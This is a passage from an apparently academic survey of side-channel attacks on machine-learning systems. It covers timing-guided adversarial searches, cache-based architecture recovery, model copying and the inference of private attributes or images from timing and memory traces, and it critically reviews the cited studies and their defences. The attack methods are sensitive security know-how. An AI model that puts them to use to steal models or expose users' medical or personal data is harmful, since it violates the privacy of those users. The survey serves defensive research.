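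A search guided by timing takes thousands of measurements, because the attacker has to compare many slightly altered inputs. The architecture is the same for every input, so observing a single run in enough detail may be enough to recover it.

### Counting active nodes on a microcontroller

A node in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A node is active when it returns a positive value. Programmers sometimes write ReLU as a branch, and on a simple processor the two sides of the branch can take different amounts of time.

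Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, exploited this on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside sensors and appliances. On an ARM Cortex-M4, an active node took two cycles longer than an inactive one. If *a* nodes are active, the running time in cycles is

T = T₀ + 2a

where T₀ is the time the network would take with no active nodes. As long as T₀ is the same for every input, the running time counts the active nodes.

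The attacker sees only the predicted label and the network's running time. They add a small amount ε to one pixel and time the network, then subtract ε from the same pixel instead and time it again. They record which version was slower, restore the pixel and go on to the next. At the end they apply all the recorded changes at once. If the label stays the same, they raise ε by 0.05 and repeat the process.

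For example, Nakai and colleagues trained a network with 224 ReLU nodes to read handwritten digits, and about 100 of the nodes were active on one image. Suppose that brightening a pixel makes 103 nodes active and darkening it makes 99 active. The brighter version takes eight cycles longer, so the attacker brightens that pixel.

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. Testing two versions of each pixel at three values of ε (0.05, 0.10 and 0.15) takes 784 × 2 × 3 = 4,704 queries. Nakai and colleagues contrast this with at least 23,000 queries for earlier attacks that didn't use scores. But the number of queries grows in proportion to image size. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so each value of ε would take 6,144 queries, and an average photograph would need more than 30,000.

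They recorded the smallest ε that made the network give a wrong label, and did the same with random noise:

| Test | Timing attack, mean ε | Random noise, mean ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNIST digits | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Ten digits, original code | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| Ten digits, constant-time ReLU | 0.38 | not reported |

The timing attack roughly halved the perturbation on the digits and cut it by about 40% on the photographs, but the altered photographs would still look badly degraded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.26 is about 66 of the 255 brightness levels, while many studies of CIFAR-10 allow a change of only 8 levels.

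Random noise is a weak baseline because it uses no information from the victim. Beating it shows that the timings contain something useful. But the attacker in this experiment also sees labels, and Nakai and colleagues didn't test whether timing does better than a label-only attack with the same number of queries.

### Why more active nodes should cause errors

A detector reports fewer boxes because its confidence falls. The number of active nodes has no such obvious link to the right answer, so the attack needs another explanation.

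A small perturbation can have a large effect partly because its changes add up when they all move a node's weighted total in the same direction. Adding a perturbation η to an input x changes that total from w·x to w·x + w·η. Suppose a node has 784 inputs, every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and each input changes by ε = 0.15. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the total rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 5.9. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel and typically move the total by only about 0.2. An attacker who maximises the number of active nodes raises many totals at once. The changes can't match every node's weights perfectly, because different nodes have different weights, but they still raise the totals much more than random noise would.

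Nakai and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they overwrote randomly chosen first-layer nodes with either zero or the average value of an active node, and recorded the probability of the correct label. This probability fell whether the number of active nodes went up or down, and the network made more errors when the number went up. The effect was especially noticeable in the network for photographs. They suggest this is because max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each region, and so pass on the inserted values instead of the original ones.

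This support is weaker than it may seem. Overwriting a node with a typical active value is a large disturbance, and almost any network will do badly if its first-layer activations are unlike those in training. The search relies on a more specific effect, that confidence falls as small pixel changes gradually activate more nodes.

A test of whether the direction of the timing difference matters is more convincing. With ReLU, the attack needed a smaller perturbation when it kept the slower version of each pixel than when it kept the faster one. With the sigmoid function, for which active nodes take less time, keeping the faster version worked better. If any consistent change to the pixels were enough, the direction wouldn't matter. Nakai and colleagues show one example and report that other samples gave the same result.

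It would also help to know whether a perturbation made for one image works on others. If activating more nodes disrupts the network regardless of what the image shows, an attacker could reuse one perturbation without timing the target image.

### Whether an attacker could measure two cycles

Two cycles last about 17 nanoseconds at 120 MHz. Changing one pixel slightly usually switches only a few nodes on or off, so the attacker has to detect differences of perhaps tens of nanoseconds. Nakai and colleagues sent the images over a serial connection and timed the replies with a Python program.

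Suppose this set-up adds noise with a standard deviation of one microsecond, and the two versions of a pixel differ by one active node. The attacker would correctly pick the slower version 50.5% of the time from a single timing of each. Being right 99% of the time would take about 39,000 timings of each version, but the total of 4,704 queries allows for only one.

The attack nevertheless did much better than random noise, so either the measurements were far more precise than this or each active node added more than two cycles. A timer on the microcontroller itself could easily be precise enough, since the chip has one core and very repeatable timing, but the attacker would have to modify the device's software to use it. Nakai and colleagues also suggest working out the running time from power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which would make this a physical attack. An attacker with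 a probe may not need the running time, though. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) describes reading the network's scores from its electromagnetic emissions and passing them to an ordinary score-based search.

To check the cause of the leak, Nakai and colleagues added two empty instructions to the faster side of the ReLU branch. The attack then needed a mean ε of 0.38 on the ten digits, more than random noise had needed on the original code. On 1,000 digits, the attack did about as badly as random noise. The change added 56 bytes to the program and at most two microseconds to each run.

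This is good evidence that the branch caused the leak, but the assembly code printed in the paper has no jump after the instruction that writes zero. A processor running the code as printed would go on to replace the zero with the original negative value. ReLU would then do nothing, and the test would have changed the network's answers as well as its timing. The missing jump is probably a misprint, since random noise caused errors at roughly similar levels before and after the change.

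The attack did no better than random noise on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Google's Coral Edge TPU, which are more powerful devices. Nakai and colleagues attribute this to the devices computing many activations in parallel. They warn that the leak could return in accelerators that save time by skipping inactive nodes. Large models normally run on parallel hardware, and optimised libraries for ordinary processors usually compute ReLU without a branch, so this leak matters mainly on small devices.

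### Timing a random forest

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a blood-pressure reading is below 140, and each result determines the next test. A tree may need three tests for one input and ten for another, so the response time depends on the paths the input takes through the trees.

*Timing Attack on Random Forests* (Dan, Shibahara and Takahashi, 2021) uses this dependence to search for adversarial examples. Suppose 62 of 100 trees vote to reject a loan application. A small change to the stated income sends the application down a different path in one tree, with eight tests instead of three, and that tree now votes to accept. The forest still rejects the application, by 61 votes to 39, so an attacker who sees only the label learns nothing. An attacker who also measures the running time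 can detect the five extra tests, which show that something inside the forest has changed.

Response times don't show whether a change to the input was useful, because a tree's path can get longer without changing its vote, and the vote can change while the path stays the same length. Dan and colleagues therefore search for inputs that change the response time, rather than trying to read the vote from it. They reason that a different response time means different answers to the trees' questions, which in turn affects the prediction.

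They search with an evolution strategy, which generates a batch of random variations, ranks them, shifts the next batch towards the best ones and repeats. It tolerates measurement errors because each shift depends on several variations, so one wrongly ranked variation does little harm. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, notes that researchers have used one such strategy extensively in attacks where the attacker can see the model's scores. The timing attack uses response time instead of the score.

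Dan and colleagues report that their attack was more likely to produce adversarial examples than a state-of-the-art label-only attack. That is a more demanding baseline than random noise, so the random-forest result is better evidence that timing can improve an attack. Still, random forests were already vulnerable to attackers without timing information. *Decision-based Evasion Attacks on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* presents a fast label-only attack and finds that random forests can be even easier to evade than support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

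A remote attacker would probably struggle to measure the differences. Even if each of the 100 trees required five more checks, and every check had to wait about 100 nanoseconds for main memory, the response would take only about 50 microseconds longer. Vanderlinden and colleagues needed nearly 3,000 requests to detect a difference of that size over the internet, and a typical small change to the input would affect far fewer trees.

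Limiting the depth of the trees reduces the variation in response time, but Dan and colleagues found that it can make the forest less accurate. Padding the shorter paths avoids this loss of accuracy. *Enhanced Outsourced and Secure Inference for Tall Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a tree whose levels run as separate services. If a classification finishes early, the system can pass a dummy value through the remaining levels so that every level does a computation. *MammothDP* (2026) goes further for boosted decision trees, a related method, with code whose branches and memory accesses don't depend on the data.

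### How a cache reveals the layers

An adversarial example made on a surrogate model is more likely to transfer (fool the victim model too) when the two models are similar, so knowing the victim's architecture should help an attacker.

Machine-learning libraries make the architecture fairly easy to observe, because they use a separate function for each type of layer. In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) used Flush+Reload to monitor these functions in TensorFlow. Their attacker runs on the same machine as the victim and shares the library's code with it, so a fast load of the code for convolutions means the victim's network has just run a convolutional layer. The order of these events gives the order of the layers.

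By watching a single prediction, the attacker could recover a nearly complete record of the network's operations. On average, the attack got about one of the 62 operations wrong in a network called VGG19, and two or three of the 173 in ResNet50. The attacker can correct some of these mistakes because networks of this kind repeat a few standard blocks. For example, every block in ResNet50 has three or four convolutions, so if a block seems to have two, the measurement must have missed at least one.

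Hong and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise 13 well-known networks from the number of layers of each type. It averaged about 90% accuracy in cross-validation and almost always identified the right family. The attack doesn't reveal the weights, because the library multiplied matrices in the same way whatever numbers they contained.

It also misses the sizes of the layers, unless the attacker watches the matrix multiplications as well. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) focused on these multiplications. A fast multiplication routine cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. An attacker who knows the block size can count the blocks to work out the dimensions of the matrices, which depend on the dimensions of the layer.

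In a convolutional layer, for example, the number of rows in the input matrix is the number of incoming channels times the area of the filter. If the previous layer produced 64 channels and the matrix has 576 rows, the filter covers 576 / 64 = 9 positions, so it is probably 3×3. For one VGG network, this reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

Yan and colleagues used both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, so their attacker doesn't have to share memory with the victim. But their attack works only if the multiplications run on the main processor. Hong and colleagues argue that their attack would also work when a graphics processor does the arithmetic, since the main processor still calls the library's functions. They tested it only on a laptop's main processor.

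A remote client can learn less. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, estimated a network's number of layers from its total running time, after timing many networks of known depth on the same type of processor. The estimate depends on the victim resembling those networks, because a wide, shallow network can take as long to run as a narrow, deep one. Doubling both the input and output channels of a convolutional layer roughly quadruples its running time.

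Duddu and colleagues then searched automatically for a surrogate of the estimated depth and found one whose accuracy was within 5% of the victim's. They expect such a surrogate to produce better adversarial examples, but models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of images.

### What the architecture adds

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, directly measured how knowing a model's architecture affects adversarial examples. They attacked ResNet18, a common image classifier, running on a graphics processor, and recovered its architecture from how long each operation took and the volume and pattern of its memory traffic.

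When Hu and colleagues used these signals to identify each operation in isolation, they got about 30% wrong. They made fewer errors with a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. Neighbouring operations help in the same way; for example, a convolution is often followed by normalisation and then ReLU. The recovered version of ResNet18 still lacked one normalisation layer and had one ReLU too many, and some layer sizes remained uncertain.

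They then made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each had to make the victim give a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. Every attack used four surrogate models together, and only the choice of surrogates varied:

| Surrogate models | Success against ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| Mixed architectures | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
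| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Models with the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

Much of the rise from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9% that Hu and colleagues emphasise comes from knowing the architecture family, which alone gives 43%. An attacker might learn the family from a cruder leak, such as layer counts, or guess it, since ResNets are very common.

The remaining gain of 33 percentage points may also overstate the benefit of the leak. The surrogates in the ResNet row had 34, 50, 101 or 152 layers, so none was a ResNet18. ResNet18 is a standard public design, and an attacker who tried several popular networks might well have included it and got a similar result without any side channel. Recovering the architecture should help more when the victim is an unusual private design, but Hu and colleagues tested transfer against only one victim.

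The other attacks have no comparable measurement:

| Attack | Attacker's position | What it recovers | Effect on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Remote client | Number of layers | Assumed |
| Hong and colleagues | Co-resident, shared library | Types and order of layers | Assumed |
| Yan and colleagues | Co-resident, same processor | Sizes of layers | Not tested |
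| Hu and colleagues | Probe on the device, simulated | Types, connections and sizes | 43% to 75.9% |

Hong and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a neural-network virus scanner. The attacker observes the scanner as it runs, trains a surrogate with the same architecture on public data, and uses the surrogate to prepare the malware. The attacker never has to send the scanner suspicious test files, which could be the main benefit of using a surrogate, even if the success rate is modest. Hong and colleagues didn't try this attack.

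They also point out that many companies retrain only the last few layers of a public network. An attacker who recognises the public network can download the weights of the layers the company left unchanged. A surrogate built from these weights would share most of the victim's weights as well as its architecture, so adversarial examples would probably transfer much better than between separately trained models.

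### Which of these signals software can read

Hu and colleagues assume a physical attacker, who has the device in hand and monitors two of its connections, one between the main and graphics processors and one to the graphics memory. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a software attacker could achieve 75.9%. They simulated the monitoring with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiling tool. *DeepSniffer*, which they published a year later, describes the signals as coming from either side channels or bus monitoring.

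Software with the administrator access that NVIDIA normally requires can use a profiler to measure how long each operation took and how much memory it read and wrote. It is harder for software to find out how the layers connect. Hu and colleagues do this by checking whether one layer reads from memory addresses that an earlier layer wrote to, and in their threat model those addresses come from a probe on the memory connection.

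Less detailed profiles might be enough to identify a known network. *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (O'Brien Weiss, 2023) predicts the architecture from totals for a whole run instead of a record of each operation. The attacker would still need access to the profile.

Adding noise to the memory traffic is a weak defence. When Hu and colleagues randomly altered the traffic volumes by 30%, the error rate in identifying layers rose only from about 8% to 16%. Hong and colleagues had more success running a tiny decoy network alongside ResNet50. The attacker then saw layers from both networks, and the number of errors rose from about 3 to between 1,283 and 2,211, but each prediction took 33–47% longer. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the decoy and tried to filter it out.

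### Copying the model itself

An attacker who knows the exact model can do more than one who knows only its architecture. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes copying small networks so that every copy gave the same answers as the original, apart from rounding errors. Adversarial examples made on the copies fooled the originals 100% of the time. The attack used only queries, but it relied on assumptions about the architecture and fails if the service limits or perturbs its answers. A side channel could reveal the architecture, or the weights themselves.

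The few relevant results from 2025 and 2026 are more about this kind of copying than about timing-guided search or surrogates with a stolen architecture. *TrEEStealer* (2026) copies decision trees from inside secure enclaves by following their execution in small steps. It also describes how Spielman and colleagues recovered the first-layer weights of small neural networks in Intel's SGX enclaves. Some activation functions access different memory pages for different inputs, so an attacker can adjust the input to a node, watch for a change in page accesses and narrow down the weight by binary search.

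Both attacks require a privileged host, which limits who can carry them out. An exact copy would still be useful if the same model runs on many machines, because the attacker would need to control only one of them to prepare adversarial examples for the rest. Copying only the first layer is less useful because the attacker would still have to train a surrogate's later layers, and how well the surrogate's adversarial examples would transfer has not been measured.

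## Recovering labels, attributes and images from data-dependent computation

The signals that guide a search for adversarial examples can also reveal what another user sent to a model. How much an attacker learns depends largely on how detailed the signal is. A single running time may narrow an input down to a class, such as "cat", or suggest a private attribute, such as an age group. A full record of memory accesses may be enough to reconstruct an approximate image of the input.

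### A running maximum that depends on the image

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which slide a small window over a grid of values and keep the largest value at each position. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, found that max-pooling in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes longer for some images than for others. On an ordinary processor, PyTorch goes through the window one value at a time and keeps a running maximum. It updates the maximum and records the position only when it meets a larger value.

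Suppose a 3×3 window contains these values:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

PyTorch reads the values row by row and updates the maximum four times, at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If 0.2 and 0.9 swapped places, it would update the maximum only once, because the first value would be the largest. The layer outputs 0.9 either way. Nine different values in random order need about 2.8 updates on average, and can need from one to nine.

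A network applies this step to thousands of windows, and the total number of updates depends on the edges and textures in the image. Images of the same class tend to share some of these, so the average running time can differ slightly between classes.

*Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023) extended the work and checked the cause by comparing one image from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In the first pooling layer, the image with more updates was the slower one in 44 of the 45 pairs. Both versions of the study replaced max pooling with average pooling, which adds up every value and has no branch. This reduced the share of class pairs that the pooling layers separated from nearly all to less than half.

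### How different the classes really are

In 2022, Shukla and colleagues counted 43 of the 45 pairs of classes as distinguishable on a small network of their own, but they used a loose criterion. They measured each class's median time in several separate runs, and counted a pair if the number of runs in which one class was slower differed from half by at least two. Two classes with identical running times would meet this criterion about a third of the time with ten runs, and about half the time with 20. The result for average pooling is therefore roughly what we would expect if there were no leak, while 43 pairs is far more than that.

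The 2023 version used a t-test with a high threshold and counted 42 pairs. The test is less strict than it looks because it treats repeated timings of one image as if each came from a new image. If every image were timed 500 times and lasting differences between images accounted for a tenth of the variance, the test would find a difference between two random samples of the same class about half the time. Comparing random halves of one class would check for this problem, but Shukla and colleagues don't report doing so. The average-pooling control shows that max pooling makes timing differ between images, but it is weaker evidence that timing differs between classes.

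The leak was also smaller in standard networks. In the five that Shukla and colleagues tested, including ResNet50 and VGG19, running times distinguished between 56% and 76% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. Pooling took almost a quarter of the running time in their own network, but in larger networks the other layers probably add enough noise to hide more of the timing difference.

### What the 99% accuracy measures

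Shukla and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the class from running times, and it was right 99.35% of the time. The classifier based each decision on the times of 100 images from the same class, so this result does not show that an attacker can identify the class of a single image from its running time. Each time was the median of 500 runs, so one decision used 50,000 runs.

Averaging the times of 100 images makes a weak signal look strong. If the average times of two classes are half a standard deviation apart, an attacker who times one image would choose the right class 60% of the time, while one who averages the times of 100 different images from the same class would be right 99.4% of the time.

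The classifier may have memorised how long particular images take to process instead of learning differences between classes. Its profile contained 100,000 images per class (1,000 rows of 100), but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 per class, so the same images must appear in many rows. Neither version of the study states that the test rows used new images, and the description suggests that the team repeated the measurements on the same ones. If so, the classifier could have relied on memorised times, and would have done just as well with ten arbitrary groups of images.

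The attacker's position was also very favourable. According to the notes published with the attack's code (IACR, *Whispering MLaaS*, 2023), the timings for the 99.35% result came from inside the victim's program, which cleared the caches before each measurement.

The 2023 version includes a more realistic test, in which an attacker with an ordinary account on the same server watches the list of running processes to see when the victim's process starts and stops. Accuracy was 91% when four processes shared a processor core and 83% when eight did. Each decision still required the victim to process 100 images of one class (80 in the eight-process test), 1,000 times each.

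In the experiment that comes closest to a result for single images, Shukla and colleagues timed 2,000 different images from each class, once each. The average times differed between classes, but some classes overlapped closely, and they don't report how often one image's time reveals its class. When they ranked the classes by total time over all 2,000 images, 80% of the positions matched the usual order. This held for four different batches, although each shared half its images with the next.

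Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only when all the victim's inputs belong to one class. They suggest that a clinic might send a batch of patients' data at once, but a batch in which every patient has the same result would be unusual.

The 2022 version describes a simple repair that takes two extra lines of code. The program puts the new value and the current maximum in a short array, then uses the result of comparing them, 0 or 1, to choose which to keep. It therefore makes the same number of assignments for every value. After this change, the accuracy of the classifier trained on the timings fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

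The repair added one to two milliseconds per image. Shukla and colleagues call this slight, but their small network seems to have taken less than a millisecond to run, so the repair may have more than doubled the running time. The new code also isn't strictly constant-time, because the array position it reads depends on the data. This should rarely matter, since the two positions will normally be in the same cache line. Meta, which develops PyTorch, acknowledged the report as valid in February 2022 but didn't consider the problem serious enough for a reward.

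### The claim about training data

Both versions of the study also claim that the leak reveals training data despite differential privacy. The team trained a network on one set of images using Opacus, a library for differentially private training. They timed this network on 1,000 other images and trained a classifier to recognise each image's class from its time. They then retrained the network with those 1,000 images included and timed it on them again. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 82.32%, which they took as a sign that the images were now in the training data.

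Any further training, though, changes a network's weights and therefore how long it takes to process particular images. The experiment needed a third network, trained on 1,000 additional images that were not the ones being timed. If the classifier's accuracy fell just as far on that network, the fall would not be evidence of membership.

The team added between 10% and 90% of the 1,000 images to the training set. Accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points each time, but showed no trend as the share increased. A real membership signal should grow as more of the images become members, but the effect of retraining need not, so this result also suggests that the drop came from retraining.

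This experiment also supports the suspicion about the 99.35% figure. The 1,000 images included 100 from each class, so every row for a class must have contained the same 100 images. The classifier's 99.25% accuracy here could come entirely from recognising those images.

Even a valid version of the test would not break differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record but gives a much weaker guarantee for 1,000 records together. The attacker would also need access to the network before and after the data was added. The 2022 version calls the experiment membership inference, but the introduction to the 2023 version says the paper does not cover membership inference.

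### The class from a single run

A network's total running time can reveal how many nodes an image activates, but not which ones. Two images that each activate 100 nodes may take equally long, even if they activate different nodes. An attacker who can see which nodes are active gets much more information about the image.

Grover, Tople and colleagues showed this in *Privado* (2018) for networks inside Intel's SGX enclaves. Their attacker has privileged control of the host, for example after taking over a cloud provider's software, and can observe which memory addresses the enclave uses. The machine-learning library Torch implemented ReLU as a branch that wrote to memory only for inactive nodes, so the pattern of accesses revealed which nodes were active.

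The attacker runs the network on images with known results, records the memory accesses, and trains a simple classifier to predict the result from them. The attacker then applies this classifier to the accesses from another user's image. The attack was 97% accurate on handwritten digits, where the network was 99% accurate, and 71% accurate on CIFAR-10, where the network was 79% accurate.

The pattern of active nodes revealed nearly as much about the class as the network's output did. The attack needs only one run on the victim's image, whereas each decision in the max-pooling experiments took thousands of runs. But it recovers only the class, and it requires control of the host and a detailed record of memory accesses. Grover and colleagues give the example of an operating system that leaves the enclave a single page of memory, so that the enclave causes a page fault whenever it needs another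 page.

Grover and colleagues' defence relies on the fact that nearly all input-dependent branches in neural-network code either assign a value or do nothing. A program can therefore find these branches automatically and replace each one with the conditional copy instruction that *OLIVE* also uses. This makes memory accesses independent of the input, and it slowed 11 networks by 17% on average. Grover and colleagues leave timing leaks to other defences.

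### Private attributes from adaptive networks

Akinsanya and Brennan tested whether timing measured over the internet could reveal private attributes. They studied adaptive networks, which do less computation on easy inputs. Some exit early, while others run only some parts of the network. In BlockDrop, for example, a small second network selects which blocks of the main network to skip for each image.

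The attacker is on the same local network as the victim and watches their encrypted traffic. The server was in South Carolina and the users were about 700 miles away in New Jersey, with a typical round trip of 13 milliseconds. Akinsanya and Brennan divided the images into groups with similar response times and measured how often the attack guessed the attribute correctly in each group:

| Network | Attribute | Guessing | All images | Most revealing group | Share of images in that group |
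|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchy-AlexNet | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 68% | 85% | 27% |
| RANet | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 69% | 86% | 23% |
| SkipNet | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 60% | 75% | 10% |
| RANet | Age group, from a face | 33% | 43% | 73% | 12% |
| SDNet | Age group, from a face | 33% | 46% | 93% | 3% |
| BlockDrop | CIFAR-10 class | 10% | 17% | 76% | 5% |

The response time reveals little for most users but a good deal for a minority. The highest figures need the most caution because they describe the best of several groups and may be based on few test images.

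The mole pictures were half benign and half malignant, which makes the result look more alarming than it would be in a clinic. The most revealing group consisted mainly of fast replies, mostly for benign moles. If only 5% of the moles sent to a real service were malignant, and RANet behaved as in the table, a fast reply would lower the chance of malignancy from 5% to about 0.8%, while a slower one would raise it only to about 7.7%. The attacker could be fairly sure that some users had benign moles, but could not single out the users with malignant ones.

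The service's owner can change who is exposed by changing how confident the neural network must be to stop early. Over a local network, a very strict setting for RANet let the attack identify every mole in the fastest group, but that group held only 0.5% of the images. With a balanced setting, the attack was 95% accurate on a fastest group that held 23% of the images, and with a relaxed setting it was 65% accurate on one that held 51%. The attack's accuracy over all images stayed between 66% and 70%. The relaxed setting also lowered the neural network's own accuracy from 87% to 84%.

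More possible paths through a neural network can make the leak worse. A version of BlockDrop with 54 blocks used 469 block combinations on CIFAR-10, and the attack was 99% accurate on its most revealing group over a local network. A version with 15 blocks used 53 combinations, and the equivalent accuracy was 88%. The group was also much smaller, at 0.3% of the images instead of 5%.

### Hidden records that the server adds

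Some services look up extra information before they run the model. For instance, an insurer might send only a patient's number, and the server would retrieve the patient's medical history and pass it to the model. The insurer sees the decision but not the history. In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) try to infer the hidden information from the response time. Because the attacker sends the request, they can repeat it as often as the service allows, which is rarely possible when the target is another user's picture.

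Asher and colleagues attribute the leak to hardware that skips multiplications by zero. When their network processed hospital records, ReLU made 80% to 90% of the values zero. The share depended on the patient. Records with one surgical procedure were processed faster and produced about 4% more zeros than records with another.

They tested Intel's standard vector instructions (AVX), its AMX matrix unit and an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor:

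| Hidden attribute | AVX | AMX | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure, ten classes | 61% | 61% | 70% |
| Sex | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| Ethnicity | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Race | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Source of admission | 41% | 44% | 51% |

The abstract of *FEATUREBLEED* reports an advantage over guessing of up to 98.87 percentage points. This figure is for caesarean section, one of ten procedures, which the attack identified 98.98% of the time. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so the difference is 88.98 points. The abstract's figure is that difference as a percentage of 90, the largest improvement possible. For marital status, the same table gives the simple difference. The average accuracy over all ten procedures, 70% on the A100, is a better measure of how well the attack works.

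A more serious problem is that the attack's classifier receives not only the running time but also the model's answer and whatever else the attacker knows about the patient. Age and a few other details might be enough to identify many caesarean sections without any timing. Showing what timing adds would require testing the same classifier without it, and Asher and colleagues don't report such a test. The accuracy for ethnicity has a similar weakness, because if three-quarters of the patients belonged to one group, always guessing that group would be right 75% of the time.

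High accuracy on one class can also hide many false alarms. In a test on medical scans, the attack recognised 56% of the heart images, but the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 18%. These figures imply that about nine in ten of the images it labelled "heart" showed something else.

The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from an experiment with networks of different sizes, which seems to have compared two groups of records. In the largest network, with about a million parameters, the groups' average times were 4.8 standard deviations apart and the attack was 99% accurate. A gap that large would be enough to produce this accuracy on its own. The next-largest network had a gap of only 0.5 standard deviations and an accuracy of 62%, so the strong result depends on a single network.

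Asher and colleagues describe the attack as practical for a remote client because the timing differences they measured were 20,000 to 40,000 processor cycles. That is roughly 10 to 20 microseconds, less than the smallest difference Vanderlinden and colleagues detected in round trips over the internet. The server's database lookup would add further noise. An attacker in the same data centre would have a much better chance.

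Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended defences in software. Asher and colleagues estimate that turning off zero-skipping would double the running time and use up to 25% more energy per operation. They prefer holding each reply until the slowest run would have finished, which added 7.24% to the response time on average and needed no extra computation. The added delay was small because all the hospital records produced similar shares of zeros. A record with far fewer zeros than usual could take longer than the fixed reply time and stand out.

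### An approximate image from memory accesses

Before a network can classify a photograph, another program has to turn the compressed file into pixels. In *Private Image Reconstruction from System Side Channels Using Generative Models*, Yuan, Wang and Zhang (2021) attacked two such programs, libjpeg for JPEG files and uPNG for PNG files. Their attack therefore doesn't depend on the neural network and would apply to any service that opens users' pictures.

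Image decoders leak information about a picture because their computation depends on its content. A JPEG file describes each small block of the picture with numbers that represent its coarse and fine detail. A patch of clear sky needs very few of these numbers, so libjpeg can skip calculations that it has to do for a patch of hair. The sequence of memory accesses therefore reveals roughly where the detail is.

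Yuan and colleagues tested three such signals: the 64-byte cache line of each access, its 4,096-byte page, and a bit that shows whether the program read or wrote.

Opening one image produced between 700,000 and 1.3 million records, and only a small share of them depended on the picture. The attacker first runs the same decoder on many known images and trains a model on the resulting pairs of images and traces. To reconstruct an unknown image, the attack then works in three stages:

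1. It folds the long trace into a grid, so that neighbouring records stay close together, and a network extracts the useful features.
2. A generative model turns these features into a coarse image.
3. A second generative model sharpens the coarse image and adds realistic detail.

Yuan and colleagues report that the reconstructions resembled the originals for all three signals, including the single bit. They also report that they could match a reconstructed face to its original among many candidates with high accuracy. A million of these bits can carry a lot of information because the order of reads and writes reflects the path the program took.

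The researchers recorded every memory access with Pin, a tool that traces a program as it runs, and then worked out what an attacker would have seen. This made the traces complete and free of noise. A privileged host can get nearly as good a trace of page accesses by interrupting an enclave after each instruction. A co-resident attacker using Prime+Probe would miss or misplace many accesses, and these experiments don't show how good the recovered images would be in that case.

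*Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) applies a similar approach to media software more generally. Attackers with physical access can instead target the network's own arithmetic. In *Leaky Nets*, for example, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered inputs from small microcontrollers by measuring their current with an oscilloscope.

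### Separating the leak from the generated detail

A generative model trained on faces can generate a convincing face without any information about the input, so a sharp reconstruction is not evidence of a large leak. An evaluation of the attack must separate what came from the trace from what the model supplied.

The final stage receives only the coarse image, not the trace, so it can't add any information about the victim's picture. If the coarse image shows a blurred mouth and the final one shows a gap between the front teeth, the gap came from the final-stage model, not the trace. The coarse image is a better guide to what leaked, but the model that produces it has also learned what faces look like, and may put two eyes in the usual place whether or not the trace revealed them.

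A simple test is to give the attack a trace from a different picture. If the output changes to resemble that picture, the trace is controlling the result. Features that stay the same come from the model.

Matching reconstructions to their originals is more useful than judging how realistic they look. An attack that ignored the trace would choose correctly among 100 candidates 1% of the time, so a much higher score shows that the trace leaked something about the image. The leak may still contain less information than the reconstructed image appears to show. Seven independent yes-or-no traits, such as dark hair, a bright background or a turned head, give 128 combinations, which could be enough to separate 100 candidates. An attack that recovered only these traits could match nearly every image and still get the fine details of the face wrong.

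The test is harder when the candidates look alike, because coarse traits no longer separate them. Unusual features are also useful for testing. If no training face has an eye patch and the reconstruction still shows one in the right place, that detail must have come from the trace. The test should also exclude everyone who appears in the training pictures, because the model could otherwise recognise a person and reproduce details from another photograph of them.

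Earlier work is further evidence that real image content leaks. Yuan and colleagues describe two attacks on libjpeg that inferred pixel values through manual analysis of the program, without a generative model to fill in missing detail. One, which used page accesses, rarely recovered colours. The pictures from both attacks were cruder, but anything correct in them must have come from the trace or from the analysts' knowledge of the decoder.

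## Recovering prompts and replies from language-model services

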